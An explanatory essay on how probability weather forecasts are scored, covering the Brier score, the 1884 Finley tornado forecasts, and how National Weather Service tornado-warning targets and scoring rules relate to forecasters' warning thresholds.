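# How scoring probability forecasts changed the behavior of weather forecasters

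## Weather forecasts, probabilities and how forecasts are checked

Many national weather services state part of the daily forecast as a probability, such as a percentage chance of rain, and grade those probabilities afterward. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published the score that became the usual way to grade them. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some scores used before 1950 rewarded forecasters for reporting something else. American forecasters have worked with probability scores since the 1960s, so their profession has a long record of how people respond when an employer starts grading their stated beliefs.

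The National Weather Service, the Weather Bureau's successor, runs 122 local forecast offices and issues about 1.5 million forecasts and 50,000 warnings a year. Meteorologists staff the local offices around the clock. They watch incoming observations, launch balloons to sample the upper air, write the public forecast for the surrounding counties and issue warnings. National centers also send out forecasts, which the National Weather Service describes as the starting point for nearly all weather forecasts in the country. Meteorologists call these forecasts guidance, whether people or computers produced them, and the local forecaster decides how closely to follow them.

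Verification is the systematic comparison of forecasts with what then happened. The word suggests confirmation, but meteorologists mean only the checking, and a forecast can verify badly. For a yes-or-no forecast the checking is a matter of counting. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international panel of specialists, teaches the method with a made-up year of daily rain forecasts:

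| | Rain fell | No rain fell |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: rain | 82 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) |
| Forecast: no rain | 23 (misses) | 222 (correct negatives) |

The forecaster was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83% of the time. Rain fell on only 105 of those days, so someone who forecast "no rain" every day would still have been right 71% of the time.

A yes-or-no forecast also discards information. A forecaster who thinks rain is slightly less likely than not has to write "no rain", the same forecast they would give if rain were very unlikely. Users also need to act at different probabilities. Gill (2008), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*, describes a farmer who spreads fertilizer only when the chance of rain reaches 80%, and an emergency agency that starts an evacuation on a 10% chance of destructive winds. The same yes-or-no threshold cannot suit both. With a probability,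 the forecaster judges the weather and leaves the decision to the user, a division of labor that Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, regards as essential. In the simplest case, protection costs C and bad weather costs an unprotected user L, so protection saves money on average whenever the probability of bad weather is higher than C/L.

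A drawback of probability forecasts is that a single one can hardly ever be right or wrong. If it rains after a 30% forecast, the forecaster has made no identifiable mistake. Only a long run of forecasts can show how good the percentages were.

### What "30% chance of rain" means

In the United States, the probability of precipitation (PoP) is the chance that at least 0.01 inch (about a quarter of a millimeter) of rain or melted snow will fall at a given point during a stated period. The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* allows periods of 1 to 12 hours, and most of the historical record uses 12. A 30% PoP for the afternoon means that a rain gauge at any one spot in the forecast area has a 30% chance of collecting at least 0.01 inch that afternoon. It does not mean that rain will cover 30% of the area or last for 30% of the afternoon. PoP also doesn't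 measure intensity, so a brief drizzle may have a higher PoP than a cloudburst.

According to the National Weather Service's *Precipitation Probability*, the forecaster multiplies the confidence that precipitation will form or arrive by the fraction of the area it would then cover. A forecaster who is 80% sure of showers over half the county writes 40%, as does one who is 40% sure of a rain band that would cover all of it. The chance of rain at any one point is the same in both cases, even though the expected weather across the county is very different.

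The chance of rain at a point can lie far below the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Edward Epstein, a meteorologist who did much of the early theory of probability forecasting, worked out the relation in 1966 for an idealized case, which Wilks reviews. Circular rain cells lie scattered at random, each with an area Q times that of the circular forecast area. If $P_p$ is the probability at a point and $P_a$ the probability somewhere in the area, then

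$$1 - P_a = (1 - P_p)^{(1 + 1/\sqrt{Q})^2}$$

If the probability of rain at any one point is 30%, the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area depends on the size of the rain cells. It is 35% when each cell is a hundred times as large as the area, and 76% when cell and area are the same size. When thunderstorms are a hundredth the size of the area, rain somewhere in it is almost certain, although the chance at any one point is still 30%.

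Most people have never been told what a "30% chance of rain" means. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities how they understood it. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "on 30% of the days like tomorrow", which the researchers treat as the standard reading. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time. A few respondents thought that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. Robert Mureau of the Dutch weather service told the researchers that meteorologists, when asked, also said it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the region.

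A probability of precipitation (PoP) expresses the forecaster's degree of belief that it will rain, but it is checked against a frequency. Epstein proposed a test of the belief: a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at one-third should be equally happy to take either side of a small bet at odds of 2 to 1 against. To check forecasts of 30%, one collects all the days that got that number and counts how many were wet. In the standard reading of a PoP as the share of "days like tomorrow" that are wet, those are the days meant. Read this way, it mostly avoids conflict with the National Weather Service, which says a PoP is not a count of how often rain has followed the same weather pattern in the past.

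### Twenty invented forecasts

Suppose that at some station, over many years, measurable rain has fallen on 30% of April days. Meteorologists call this long-run frequency for a place and season climatology, and anyone can issue it as a forecast without checking the current weather. Now take twenty April days, six of them with rain. It rained on one of the ten days when the morning weather map looked settled, and on five of the ten when it looked unsettled.

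Three forecasters cover the period. Ames says 10% on the settled days and 50% on the unsettled days. Boyd says 30% every day. Cole says 0% on the settled days and 100% on the unsettled days.

| Forecaster | Settled days (rain on 1 of 10) | Unsettled days (rain on 5 of 10) | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 10% | 50% | 0.17 | 19% |
| Boyd | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0% |
| Cole | 0% | 100% | 0.30 | −43% |

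Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Ames is calibrated because it rained after one in ten of the 10% forecasts and five in ten of the 50% forecasts. Boyd is also calibrated, since it rained on six of the twenty days for which Boyd said 30%, but these forecasts gave people no more information than an almanac would.

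Boyd's forecasts lack resolution, the degree to which the frequencies that follow different forecasts differ from climatology. Ames sorts the days into a group where rain fell 10% of the time and a group where it fell 50% of the time, both well away from 30%. Cole sorts the days into the same groups, so Cole's forecasts have the same resolution as Ames's, but they give the wrong probabilities. A user who kept a tally could correct Cole's forecasts by reading "100%" as 50% and "0%" as 10%, but a tally would not help with Boyd's.

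Sharpness is how close the stated probabilities are to 0% or 100%, regardless of the weather that follows. Cole is as sharp as a forecaster can be, but anyone can be equally sharp by forecasting only 0% or 100%, however weak the evidence. Such a forecaster is calibrated only if they are never wrong, and no one forecasting rain avoids errors for long.

The Brier score in the table is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, so lower is better. The skill score is the fraction by which a forecast improves on the Brier score of a reference forecast, here climatology. Ames beats climatology by 19%. Cole saw the same maps as Ames but does worse than climatology, which requires no maps. The reference matters because some weather is easier to forecast. For example, a forecaster needs no skill to get a nearly perfect Brier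 score by predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

The twenty days in the example are invented, so their results are neater than real ones would usually be. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 10% on ten occasions will see exactly one wet day only about 39% of the time. In 1966, before he had seen any verification of the new probability-of-precipitation forecasts (PoPs), Epstein thought a stated 50% was compatible with a real frequency anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%. Ten forecasts of 50%, with rain following five, would have narrowed the standard deviation of his estimate only from about 15 percentage points to 11. By 1980, half a year of PoPs from across the country amounted to about 12,000 forecasts, and Wilks puts the remaining uncertainty at around 2.5 points.

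### From odds to ensembles

Forecasters expressed uncertainty in numbers long before they had good ways to score those numbers. Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, found odds and probabilities in some weather forecasts more than 200 years old. Until then, meteorologists had generally credited the first such forecasts to W. E. Cooke, whom Hutchison (1980), in *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer*, records as Government Astronomer of Western Australia from 1896. In 1906 Cooke proposed that forecasters give each part of a forecast a weight from 5 to 1. As Gill reproduces the scale, a 5 was almost certain, a 4 would be wrong about once in ten times and a 3 about four times in ten, while a 2 was "just possible" and a 1 "the barest possibility". The same bulletin might give "fine weather" a 5 and "light coastal showers" a 2. The 4s and 3s had stated failure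 rates, so a reader who kept records could have checked them. The 2 was less clear because it also meant that any showers would not be heavy, which combined the chance of rain with the amount.

In Sweden, Anders Ångström discussed probability forecasting and the value of forecasts in papers published in 1919 and 1922. They remained largely unknown until *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting* (Liljas and Murphy, 1994) described them. Cleve Hallenbeck, an American forecaster, published percentage forecasts of a clearly defined event in 1920, perhaps the first in the modern form. Brier wrote about verifying forecasters' stated confidence in 1944 and published his score in 1950. In the mid-1950s the Weather Bureau and a private firm, the Travelers Weather Service, began trials of rain probabilities at selected places. The Bureau extended them nationwide in 1965 and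 began to verify them nationally in 1966. Dutch forecasters gave the public chances of rain from 1975, and the German media followed in the late 1980s. In 1969 Epstein described what Wilks recognizes as ensemble forecasting, in which forecasters run a weather model many times from slightly different starting points and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results. James Murphy's *Ensembles and probabilities in the 1980s* recounts how the British Met Office tried ensembles in its monthly forecasts during that decade, and ensembles entered regular operations in the 1990s. An article in *Tiempo y Clima* (2014) points out that probability forecasts go back to the early 1900s, correcting the view of some forecasters in the 1990s that probabilities were a novelty the 1992 ensemble system had forced on them.

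### Hedging, and how anyone could know

Allan Murphy, who was Epstein's student and wrote the 1998 history, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It can match the forecaster's own best judgment (consistency), match the weather (quality), or help somebody decide (value). Hedging, which means issuing a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, is a failure of consistency. Playing the score is the narrower practice of choosing a forecast for its effect on the score, not for its truth. Forecasters can also hedge for reasons unrelated to scores, such as fear of public anger over a ruined weekend.

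In everyday use, "hedging" can mean giving a probability instead of a firm answer, and Gill notes that many users see any probability as an attempt to dodge responsibility. In the technical sense, a forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 30% is hedging if they forecast "no rain", but not if they forecast 30%. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty in a forecast is "an extreme form of inconsistency".

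A historian can't tell from the record what a forecaster believed. If Boyd never saw the morning map, then forecasting 30% every day was honest. If Boyd saw what Ames saw, privately believed 10% on some days and 50% on others, and wrote 30% to stay out of trouble, then Boyd was hedging on all twenty days. The forecasts, outcomes and score are the same in both cases.

Researchers have studied the problem using archives of scored forecasts, experiments and surveys. The archives are the largest body of evidence. In *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), Murphy and Winkler thought their field unique in having very large sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail. An archive is excellent evidence of calibration and resolution, but it provides only indirect evidence of hedging, such as forecasters using some percentages unusually rarely. In experiments, researchers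 can set the task and the instructions. Murphy and Winkler reported three experiments in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973). However, forecasters who know they are in an experiment may take more care than they would on an ordinary night shift. In surveys, forecasters explain directly what they mean by a number and how they reach it, so the results depend on candid answers.

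Meteorologists' accounts of what they and their colleagues did are another source of evidence. These accounts are patchy and often secondhand, but they can include details missing from the numerical data. Two Greek civil-protection experts told Gigerenzer and colleagues that meteorologists in Greece would often meet just before a television broadcast, argue over the forecast and agree on a common one. An archive of those broadcasts would contain the agreed forecast but not the individual opinions behind it.

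## How yes-or-no scores are played: tornado forecasts from 1884 to today

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, began forecasting tornadoes as an experiment. Twice a day he studied the latest weather map and declared conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States "favorable" or "unfavorable" for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. He published the results that July. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the three months and, like Finley, counts "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado:

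| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley graded himself by percent correct, the share of forecasts that were right. He was right 2,708 times in 2,803, or 96.6%. If he had forecast "no tornado" every time, he would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

The difference comes from the top row. A constant "no tornado" would have been wrong on Finley's 28 hits but right on his 72 false alarms, so he made 44 fewer correct forecasts than it would have. Forecasting a tornado raises a forecaster's expected percent correct only when the tornado's probability is above 50%, and the weather maps of the 1880s seldom justified that much confidence. Finley beat the constant forecast only in his eight-hour forecasts for May, when tornadoes followed 8 of his 10 "favorable" forecasts.

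Finley was evidently not gaming his score, since he could have raised it by always forecasting no tornado. Some of his apparent false alarms may also have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. He had a little over 800 reporting stations and admitted that they were too few to cover the districts.

### How Finley's critics scored him

The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied within two months, in the same journal. He objected that Finley had treated "no tornado" as if it were as hard to forecast as "tornado", although tornadoes had occurred on fewer than one occasion in fifty. Gilbert left out the 2,680 correct negatives and divided the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, which gave Finley 28/123, or 0.228. Later meteorologists reinvented this measure at least twice, as the threat score in 1949 and as the critical success index in 1975. The National Weather Service's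 *Verification Procedures* (2009) uses the 1975 name and also applies the index to sudden freezes.

Gilbert saw a flaw in his own measure, which tends to give higher scores for common events than for rare ones. He also wanted to exclude hits due to chance. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 occasions, about 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado. Subtracting 1.8 from both the hits and the total gives a score of 0.216.

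Finley had forecast a tornado on 54.9% of the 51 occasions when one occurred and on 2.6% of the 2,752 when none did. The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce used the difference between these rates, 0.523, as Finley's score. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle devised a score that gave Finley 0.142, but it would give a perfect 1 to a forecaster who was wrong every time. In 1888 Doolittle credited Finley with "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations", referring to percent correct.

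By then the same 2,803 forecasts had scores ranging from 0.142 to 0.966. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen argued in 1893 that no single number could express the worth of a set of forecasts, any more than it could express the worth of a person or a nation. He preferred to look at the weather that followed each kind of forecast. By that standard Finley knew a good deal about tornadoes, because one was about thirty times as likely after he had forecast it. Tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others.

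The critics argued about how to describe forecasts that Finley had already made. Murphy found no evidence that any of them asked how a score might change what later forecasters chose to predict. The earliest mention of that question he found was in Brier's 1950 paper, where Brier complained of forecasters playing the system.

### When to say yes

Two other measures now appear beside the critical success index. The hit rate is the share of events that the forecaster forecast, 28 of 51 or 55% for Finley, and the National Weather Service calls it the probability of detection. The false alarm ratio is the share of "yes" forecasts that no event follows, 72% for Finley. (The 2.6% in Peirce's score also counts false alarms, but as a share of the occasions without a tornado.)

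Anyone can do well on either the hit rate or the false alarm ratio alone. Forecasting a tornado everywhere, every day, gives a hit rate of 100%, and forecasting one only when it is practically certain brings the false alarm ratio close to zero. The critical success index penalizes both strategies because misses and false alarms each lower it. To maximize the index, a forecaster still has to choose how probable a tornado must be before forecasting one, and the best threshold follows from the formula.

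Suppose that the index over a long run of forecasts is C, and that the forecaster gives the next storm a probability p of producing a tornado. If the forecaster says nothing, a tornado counts as a miss. The denominator (hits, misses and false alarms together) then grows by 1 with probability p, and the numerator stays as it was. If the forecaster warns, the denominator grows by 1 whatever happens, and the numerator grows by 1 with probability p. Compared with silence, a warning therefore adds p to the numerator on average and 1 − p to the denominator. It improves the index when the ratio of these two amounts is higher than the index itself:

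$$\frac{p}{1-p} > C, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{C}{1+C}$$

With an index of 0.25, the forecaster should warn whenever the probability is above 20%, even though most of those warnings will be false alarms.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a forecaster has 25 hits out of 100 hits, misses and false alarms combined, and now faces twenty more storms. If each storm has a 25% chance of producing a tornado, five should produce one. Warning on all twenty makes the index 30/120, or 0.250, and warning on none makes it 25/105, or 0.238. If each storm has only a 15% chance, three should produce a tornado, and the index is 0.233 after warning on all twenty and 0.243 after warning on none.

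The threshold never rises above 50%, because the index cannot exceed 1. It is lowest for the events that are hardest to forecast. For example, a forecaster whose best possible index is 0.1 should warn when the probability reaches 9%.

Peirce's score leads to a much lower threshold. With Finley's totals, forecasting a tornado that has probability p adds an average of p/51 to the share of tornadoes that were forecast and (1 − p)/2,752 to the share of non-tornado cases that were false alarms. The score is the first share minus the second, so a tornado forecast raises it on average whenever p is above 51/2,803, or 1.8%, which is the frequency of tornadoes in the sample.

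| Score | Finley's result | Best policy for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 96.6% | Forecast a tornado above 50% |
| Critical success index | 0.228 | Forecast a tornado above about 19% |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | Forecast a tornado above 1.8% |
| Hit rate alone | 55% | Always forecast a tornado |
| False alarm ratio alone | 72% | Forecast a tornado only when nearly certain |

A forecaster who believes the chance of a tornado is 10% should therefore say "yes" if the employer uses Peirce's score and "no" if it uses the critical success index.

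None of these thresholds reflects the burden of acting on a warning or the harm it can prevent. Nichols, an American writer on the value of forecasts, pointed out in 1890 that a probability too low for an ordinary weather prediction might still justify a tornado warning, because so much more was at stake. If the burden of taking shelter is a fiftieth of the loss it prevents, a family should want a warning at 2%. A forecaster trying to maximize the critical success index would instead wait for a probability that depends on how good the forecasts are, which is irrelevant to the family's decision.

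A yes-or-no forecaster needs both an estimate of how likely a tornado is and a rule for how likely it must be to issue a warning. No threshold is honest in itself, so someone has to choose one.

### Three national targets

A modern tornado warning covers a much smaller area and a shorter time than one of Finley's forecasts. A forecaster in a local office watches radar and takes reports from spotters, and issues a warning when a tornado seems imminent or is already on the ground. Most warnings last between half an hour and an hour.

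The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires US federal agencies to set measurable goals and report on them every year. For tornado warnings, as Schoor, Gibbs and Camp (2018), in *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, explain, the measures under the act are the probability of detection, the false alarm ratio and the lead time, which is the time between a warning and the tornado. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) list early goals and results, and Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, a review for the Commerce Department's inspector general, give the current goals:

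| Fiscal year | Detection | False alarm ratio | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 goal | 72% | 70% | 12 min |
| 2004 result | 75% | 74% | 13 min |
| 2005 goal | 73% | 73% | 13 min |
| 2005 result | 75% | 77% | 13 min |
| 2011 goal, as planned in 2006 | 76% | 74% | 15 min |
| Current goal | at least 72% | at most 71% | at least 13 min |

In 2004 and 2005 the agency met its goals for detection and lead time but had too many false alarms. It then eased the false alarm goal to 75% for 2006. The agency now aims for fewer false alarms than it did in the 2006 plan and accepts a lower detection rate and shorter lead times. Changes in scoring make the goals slightly harder to compare, but the agency's priorities have clearly shifted.

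With a given amount of skill, forecasters can't improve detection and false alarms together. Lowering the probability at which they warn catches more tornadoes but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Taken at face value, the current goals for both imply a critical success index of about 0.26. If that were the highest index a service could achieve, it would be warning at a probability of about 21%. The goals therefore largely determine the warning threshold, although they don't mention a probability.

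Until October 2007, forecasters warned whole counties. Since then they have drawn a shape on the map around the storm's likely path, so fewer people outside the path receive the warning. The National Weather Service changed its scoring at the same time. Under the county system, a warning issued after the tornado had touched down still counted as a full hit for detection. Brooks and Correia (2018) point out in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* that a service that never warned before a tornado formed, but spotted every one soon afterward, would have had a perfect detection score. The new system divides each tornado into one-minute segments and gives credit for the share that fell under a warning.

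The old lead-time figure was also hard to interpret. The agency averaged lead time over all tornadoes and entered zero for those with a late warning or none, so the average could rise because forecasters warned earlier or because they warned before more of the tornadoes. Brooks and Correia found that the rise came entirely from warning before more of them. From 1986 to 2011, advance warnings came 18.8 minutes before the tornado on average, with no significant trend, while the share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from 26% to 70%. With advance warnings constant at 18.8 minutes, that increase alone would lift the official average from about 5 minutes to about 13.

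### More skill, or a different threshold?

Detection can rise because forecasters have become better at recognizing tornadoes or because they have become more willing to issue warnings. Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory to distinguish these explanations. The method separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes.

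Brooks and Correia assume that each threatening storm gives the forecaster some amount of evidence for a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to give more, but the two groups overlap. They treat each group as a bell curve with the same spread and measure skill as the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The forecaster warns when the evidence passes a threshold. Better radar or science moves the peaks apart, so the forecaster can catch more tornadoes with no more false alarms. Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms without changing skill.

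The model shows how steep the trade can be. Brooks and Correia assume that one threatening storm in ten produces a tornado, which they call arbitrary, and they put the distance between the peaks at roughly 1 to 1.35 for the years 2008–2011. Taking 1.35 and 10,000 threatening storms, of which 1,000 produce tornadoes, the model gives:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tornado at which the forecaster warns | 12% | 22% |
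| Tornadoes with a warning | 700 | 500 |
| False alarms | 1,841 | 797 |
| False alarm ratio | 72% | 61% |
| Critical success index | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The forecaster knows the same amount about storms in both columns. Raising the threshold avoids about five false alarms for every additional tornado that strikes without warning. The higher threshold is almost exactly the one that maximizes the critical success index, since 0.28/1.28 is 22%.

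Brooks and Correia used every tornado and tornado warning in the agency's database from 1986 to 2016. They sorted the tornadoes by whether a warning came before the tornado, during it or not at all, and applied the same definitions to every year, regardless of the official ones at the time.

| Year | Warning before | Warning during | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
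| 2003 | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2012 | 63% | 12% | 26% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

By their analysis, skill improved in the early 1990s, most likely because the agency was installing a national network of Doppler radars. Detection kept rising in the late 1990s, but mainly because forecasters had lowered their threshold for issuing warnings. Skill improved again in the early 2000s. Brooks had proposed the threshold explanation for the 1990s in an earlier paper. In a published comment, Glahn (2005) called that paper provocative and noted that Brooks had offered the explanation as one possible interpretation of the plotted results.

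The largest change in the record came in 2012. Forecasters warned in advance of 67% of tornadoes in an average year between 2002 and 2011, but 51% between 2013 and 2016. At 1,400 tornadoes a year, the average that Bewley and colleagues give for 2008–2022, that means more than 200 additional tornadoes a year without an advance warning. Mean lead time for tornadoes with an advance warning fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6. False alarms also fell, as a higher threshold for warning would produce, and Brooks and Correia found that overall skill stayed about the same. In *NWS Tornado Warnings*, a regional analysis that runs to 2017, Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019) also found that false alarms and detection fell together from 2012.

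Brooks and Correia connect the change to the spring of 2011, when a tornado in Joplin, Missouri, killed more than 150 people and official reviews called for fewer false alarms. In 2012, forecasters also began to shorten their warnings, from the usual 45 minutes to 30. Shorter warnings alone lower detection and lead time, because a tornado may form after the warning expires. The published totals do not show how much of the fall came from shorter warnings and how much from the higher threshold.

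Other explanations fit the 2012 changes less well. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes had changed too little to account for even a tenth of the fall in detection. A run of quieter years should have brought more false alarms, since forecasters do better during large outbreaks, but false alarms fell. The most useful comparison is with severe thunderstorm warnings, which come from the same agency but which nobody had been pressing to make with fewer false alarms. Those warnings showed little or no change in 2012.

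All of this is inferred from totals, since Brooks and Correia did not ask forecasters why they had changed. Bewley and colleagues interviewed people in and around the agency, who acknowledged the decline but could not determine its cause, so the review relies on Brooks and Correia's explanation. The review's figures, which end in fiscal 2022, show that the new pattern lasted. The agency met its false alarm goal in 9 of 12 years and has not met either of the other two goals since 2011.

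Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who spent a long career at the National Weather Service and its parent agency, blames the trouble with tornado warnings on their loss of priority. Gerard wrote *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026) after an October 2026 outbreak in which a tornado near San Mateo, New Mexico, showed clearly on radar but had no warning. In Gerard's account, tornado warnings were the agency's first concern in the 1990s, but training and new tools dwindled once leaders came to regard the problem as solved. Gerard remembers people saying in meetings that there was no requirement to improve tornado warnings, and notes that the trouble began long before the staff losses of 2025.

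A gradual loss of expertise should reduce hits without reducing false alarms, and it should take longer than a year. The break in 2012 therefore looks much more like a new threshold for issuing warnings. Gerard's explanation is more convincing for the years afterward, because a service that was still gaining skill could have recovered some of the lost detection while keeping its false alarm rate low.

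### Playing the score or following a policy

A forecaster might raise the threshold for issuing a warning to improve a false alarm statistic, which is playing the score, or because the public wants fewer false alarms. Both motives lead to the same warnings, so the national totals cannot distinguish between them, but the totals do show whether forecasters changed their behavior when the scoring changed.

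Forecasters' behavior mostly did not change when the scoring rules changed in 2007. The new rules gave partial credit, instead of a full hit, for a warning issued after a tornado had begun. If many forecasters had been issuing these late warnings to raise their detection scores, the warnings should have become rarer. Instead, the share of tornadoes with late warnings rose slightly, from 7.8% in 2006 to 8.2% in 2008 and 8.8% in 2009. Late warnings jumped only in 2012, when the scoring rules stayed the same. Missing the false alarm goal in 2004 and 2005 had no obvious effect either. Forecasters continued to warn ahead of about two-thirds of tornadoes, and the agency relaxed the goal.

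This is fairly good evidence that forecasters weren't widely playing the score, though individual offices may have behaved differently, and the switch to storm-shaped warnings in 2007 could have hidden a small effect. The results since 2011 also support this conclusion, because an agency that cared mainly about its scores would be unlikely to give up two of its three goals to meet the third. Forecasters seem to have responded, within about a year, to a public disaster and to what their agency then asked of them. That was a legitimate response to the policy, whether or not the policy was wise.

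The targets may still distort priorities, because they count every tornado equally. *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024) criticizes them for not varying with tornado intensity. Of the 1,400 tornadoes in an average year, about 1,170 fall in the two weakest of the six damage classes and only 44 in the three strongest. Someone trying to raise the national detection figure should therefore concentrate on weak tornadoes, which seldom kill. Forecasters did the opposite after 2011, when detection fell mostly for weak tornadoes. For the three strongest classes, the agency has met its lead-time goal since 2008.

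The clearest case of a flattering number is the agency's own figure for tornado lead time. Since fiscal 2008 the agency has averaged lead time over every minute of a tornado's life, but until at least 2025 it told the public and Congress that lead time was the interval between the warning and the tornado. Bewley and colleagues give the example of a 16-minute tornado near Dallas in December 2022. The warning came 7 minutes after touchdown, so the lead time was zero by the public definition. The internal method counts the minutes before the warning as zero and the later ones as 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The total of 45, divided by 17 segments, gives an official lead time of 2.65 minutes. Longer tornadoes also improve the figure, by half a minute for each extra minute on the ground if the warning came before touchdown.

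Overall, the change of method made lead times look 12%, or 0.85 minutes, longer. Bewley and colleagues found no record of why the agency had adopted it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the parent agency, says the minute-by-minute average better reflects the warning that a person at a given spot along the path receives. That is a reasonable argument for the method, but not for the wrong label, which the agency has agreed to correct.

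Whether the higher threshold was worthwhile depends on how much harm false alarms and missed tornadoes do. Brooks and Correia knew of no study that had estimated this. They cite earlier research suggesting that longer lead times reduce deaths only up to about 15 minutes. If so, the drop in average lead time from 18.8 minutes to 15.6 may have done little harm, and the greater danger comes from the additional tornadoes that arrive with no warning. In its reply to the 2025 review, the parent agency said it would consider using decision theory to assess its warnings and looking at all the measures together. Using decision theory would require it to estimate the harm done by a false alarm, including the burden of an unnecessary trip to the basement.

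## The Brier score and what it costs to misreport a belief

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the forecasts with the best scores were not always the most useful. A forecaster could ignore the verification system or let it "do the forecasting for him" by hedging or playing the system. The second choice was tempting because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather.

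Brier wanted a verification system that would have no undesirable influence on forecasters. He thought this was difficult or even impossible in general, but he believed it could be done with probability forecasts. A tornado forecaster who has to say yes or no needs a threshold, and the best threshold depends on the score, but a forecaster who states a probability doesn't need one. In a 1944 paper that Lyons quotes, Brier had already argued that the forecaster's duty ends with providing accurate and unbiased probabilities.

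### Ten forecasts of rain

Brier's formula works for any number of weather categories. On each of n occasions, the forecaster divides 100% among r categories, such as rain and no rain. If $f_{ij}$ is the probability given to category j on occasion i, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others, the score is

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

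A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance also gives dry weather a 30% chance. If it rains, both numbers are off by 0.3, and the forecast scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If it stays dry, both are off by 0.7 and the forecast scores 0.98. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

The two errors in a rain forecast are always the same size, so weather services later counted only one of them. This halved the score, which now runs from 0 to 1. It is the same mean squared difference used to score Ames at 0.17 and Cole at 0.30.

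Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions.

| Forecasts | Brier's 1950 score | Halved score |
|---|---|---|
| The ten actual forecasts | 0.19 | 0.095 |
| 30% every time | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 20% every time | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0% every time | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The best constant forecast is 30%, the observed frequency of rain, but nobody could have known this beforehand. Brier supposed that the climatological figure was 20%, and always forecasting 20% scores 0.44. A forecaster who recognized that the period would be wetter than usual could improve on that score without being able to tell the wet days from the dry ones. The last row, which Brier did not include, shows that a forecaster who always rules out rain gets the worst score in the table despite being right seven times in ten.

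The Weather Bureau's Short Range Forecast Development Section had used the score for several months on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. Some members criticized it at first, which Brier attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with confidence. He expected forecasters to learn quickly that they could not improve their scores by forecasting only 0% or 100%, unless they were skilled enough to justify that certainty.

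### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Brier showed that a forecaster who repeats one number does best with the frequency of the event. A similar argument covers a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and reports p. If it rains, the (halved) score is $(1-p)^2$, and if it stays dry, the score is $p^2$. The forecaster therefore expects a score of

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = p^2-2pq+q = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

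The term $q(1-q)$ depends only on the forecaster's belief. The other term, $(p-q)^2$, is zero when the report matches the belief and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 30%, 0.25 from reporting 50%, and 0.30 from reporting 0%.

In this calculation, q is the forecaster's own belief. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, consider it misleading to call q the true probability, because two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same day. A badly informed forecaster will get bad scores, but should still expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

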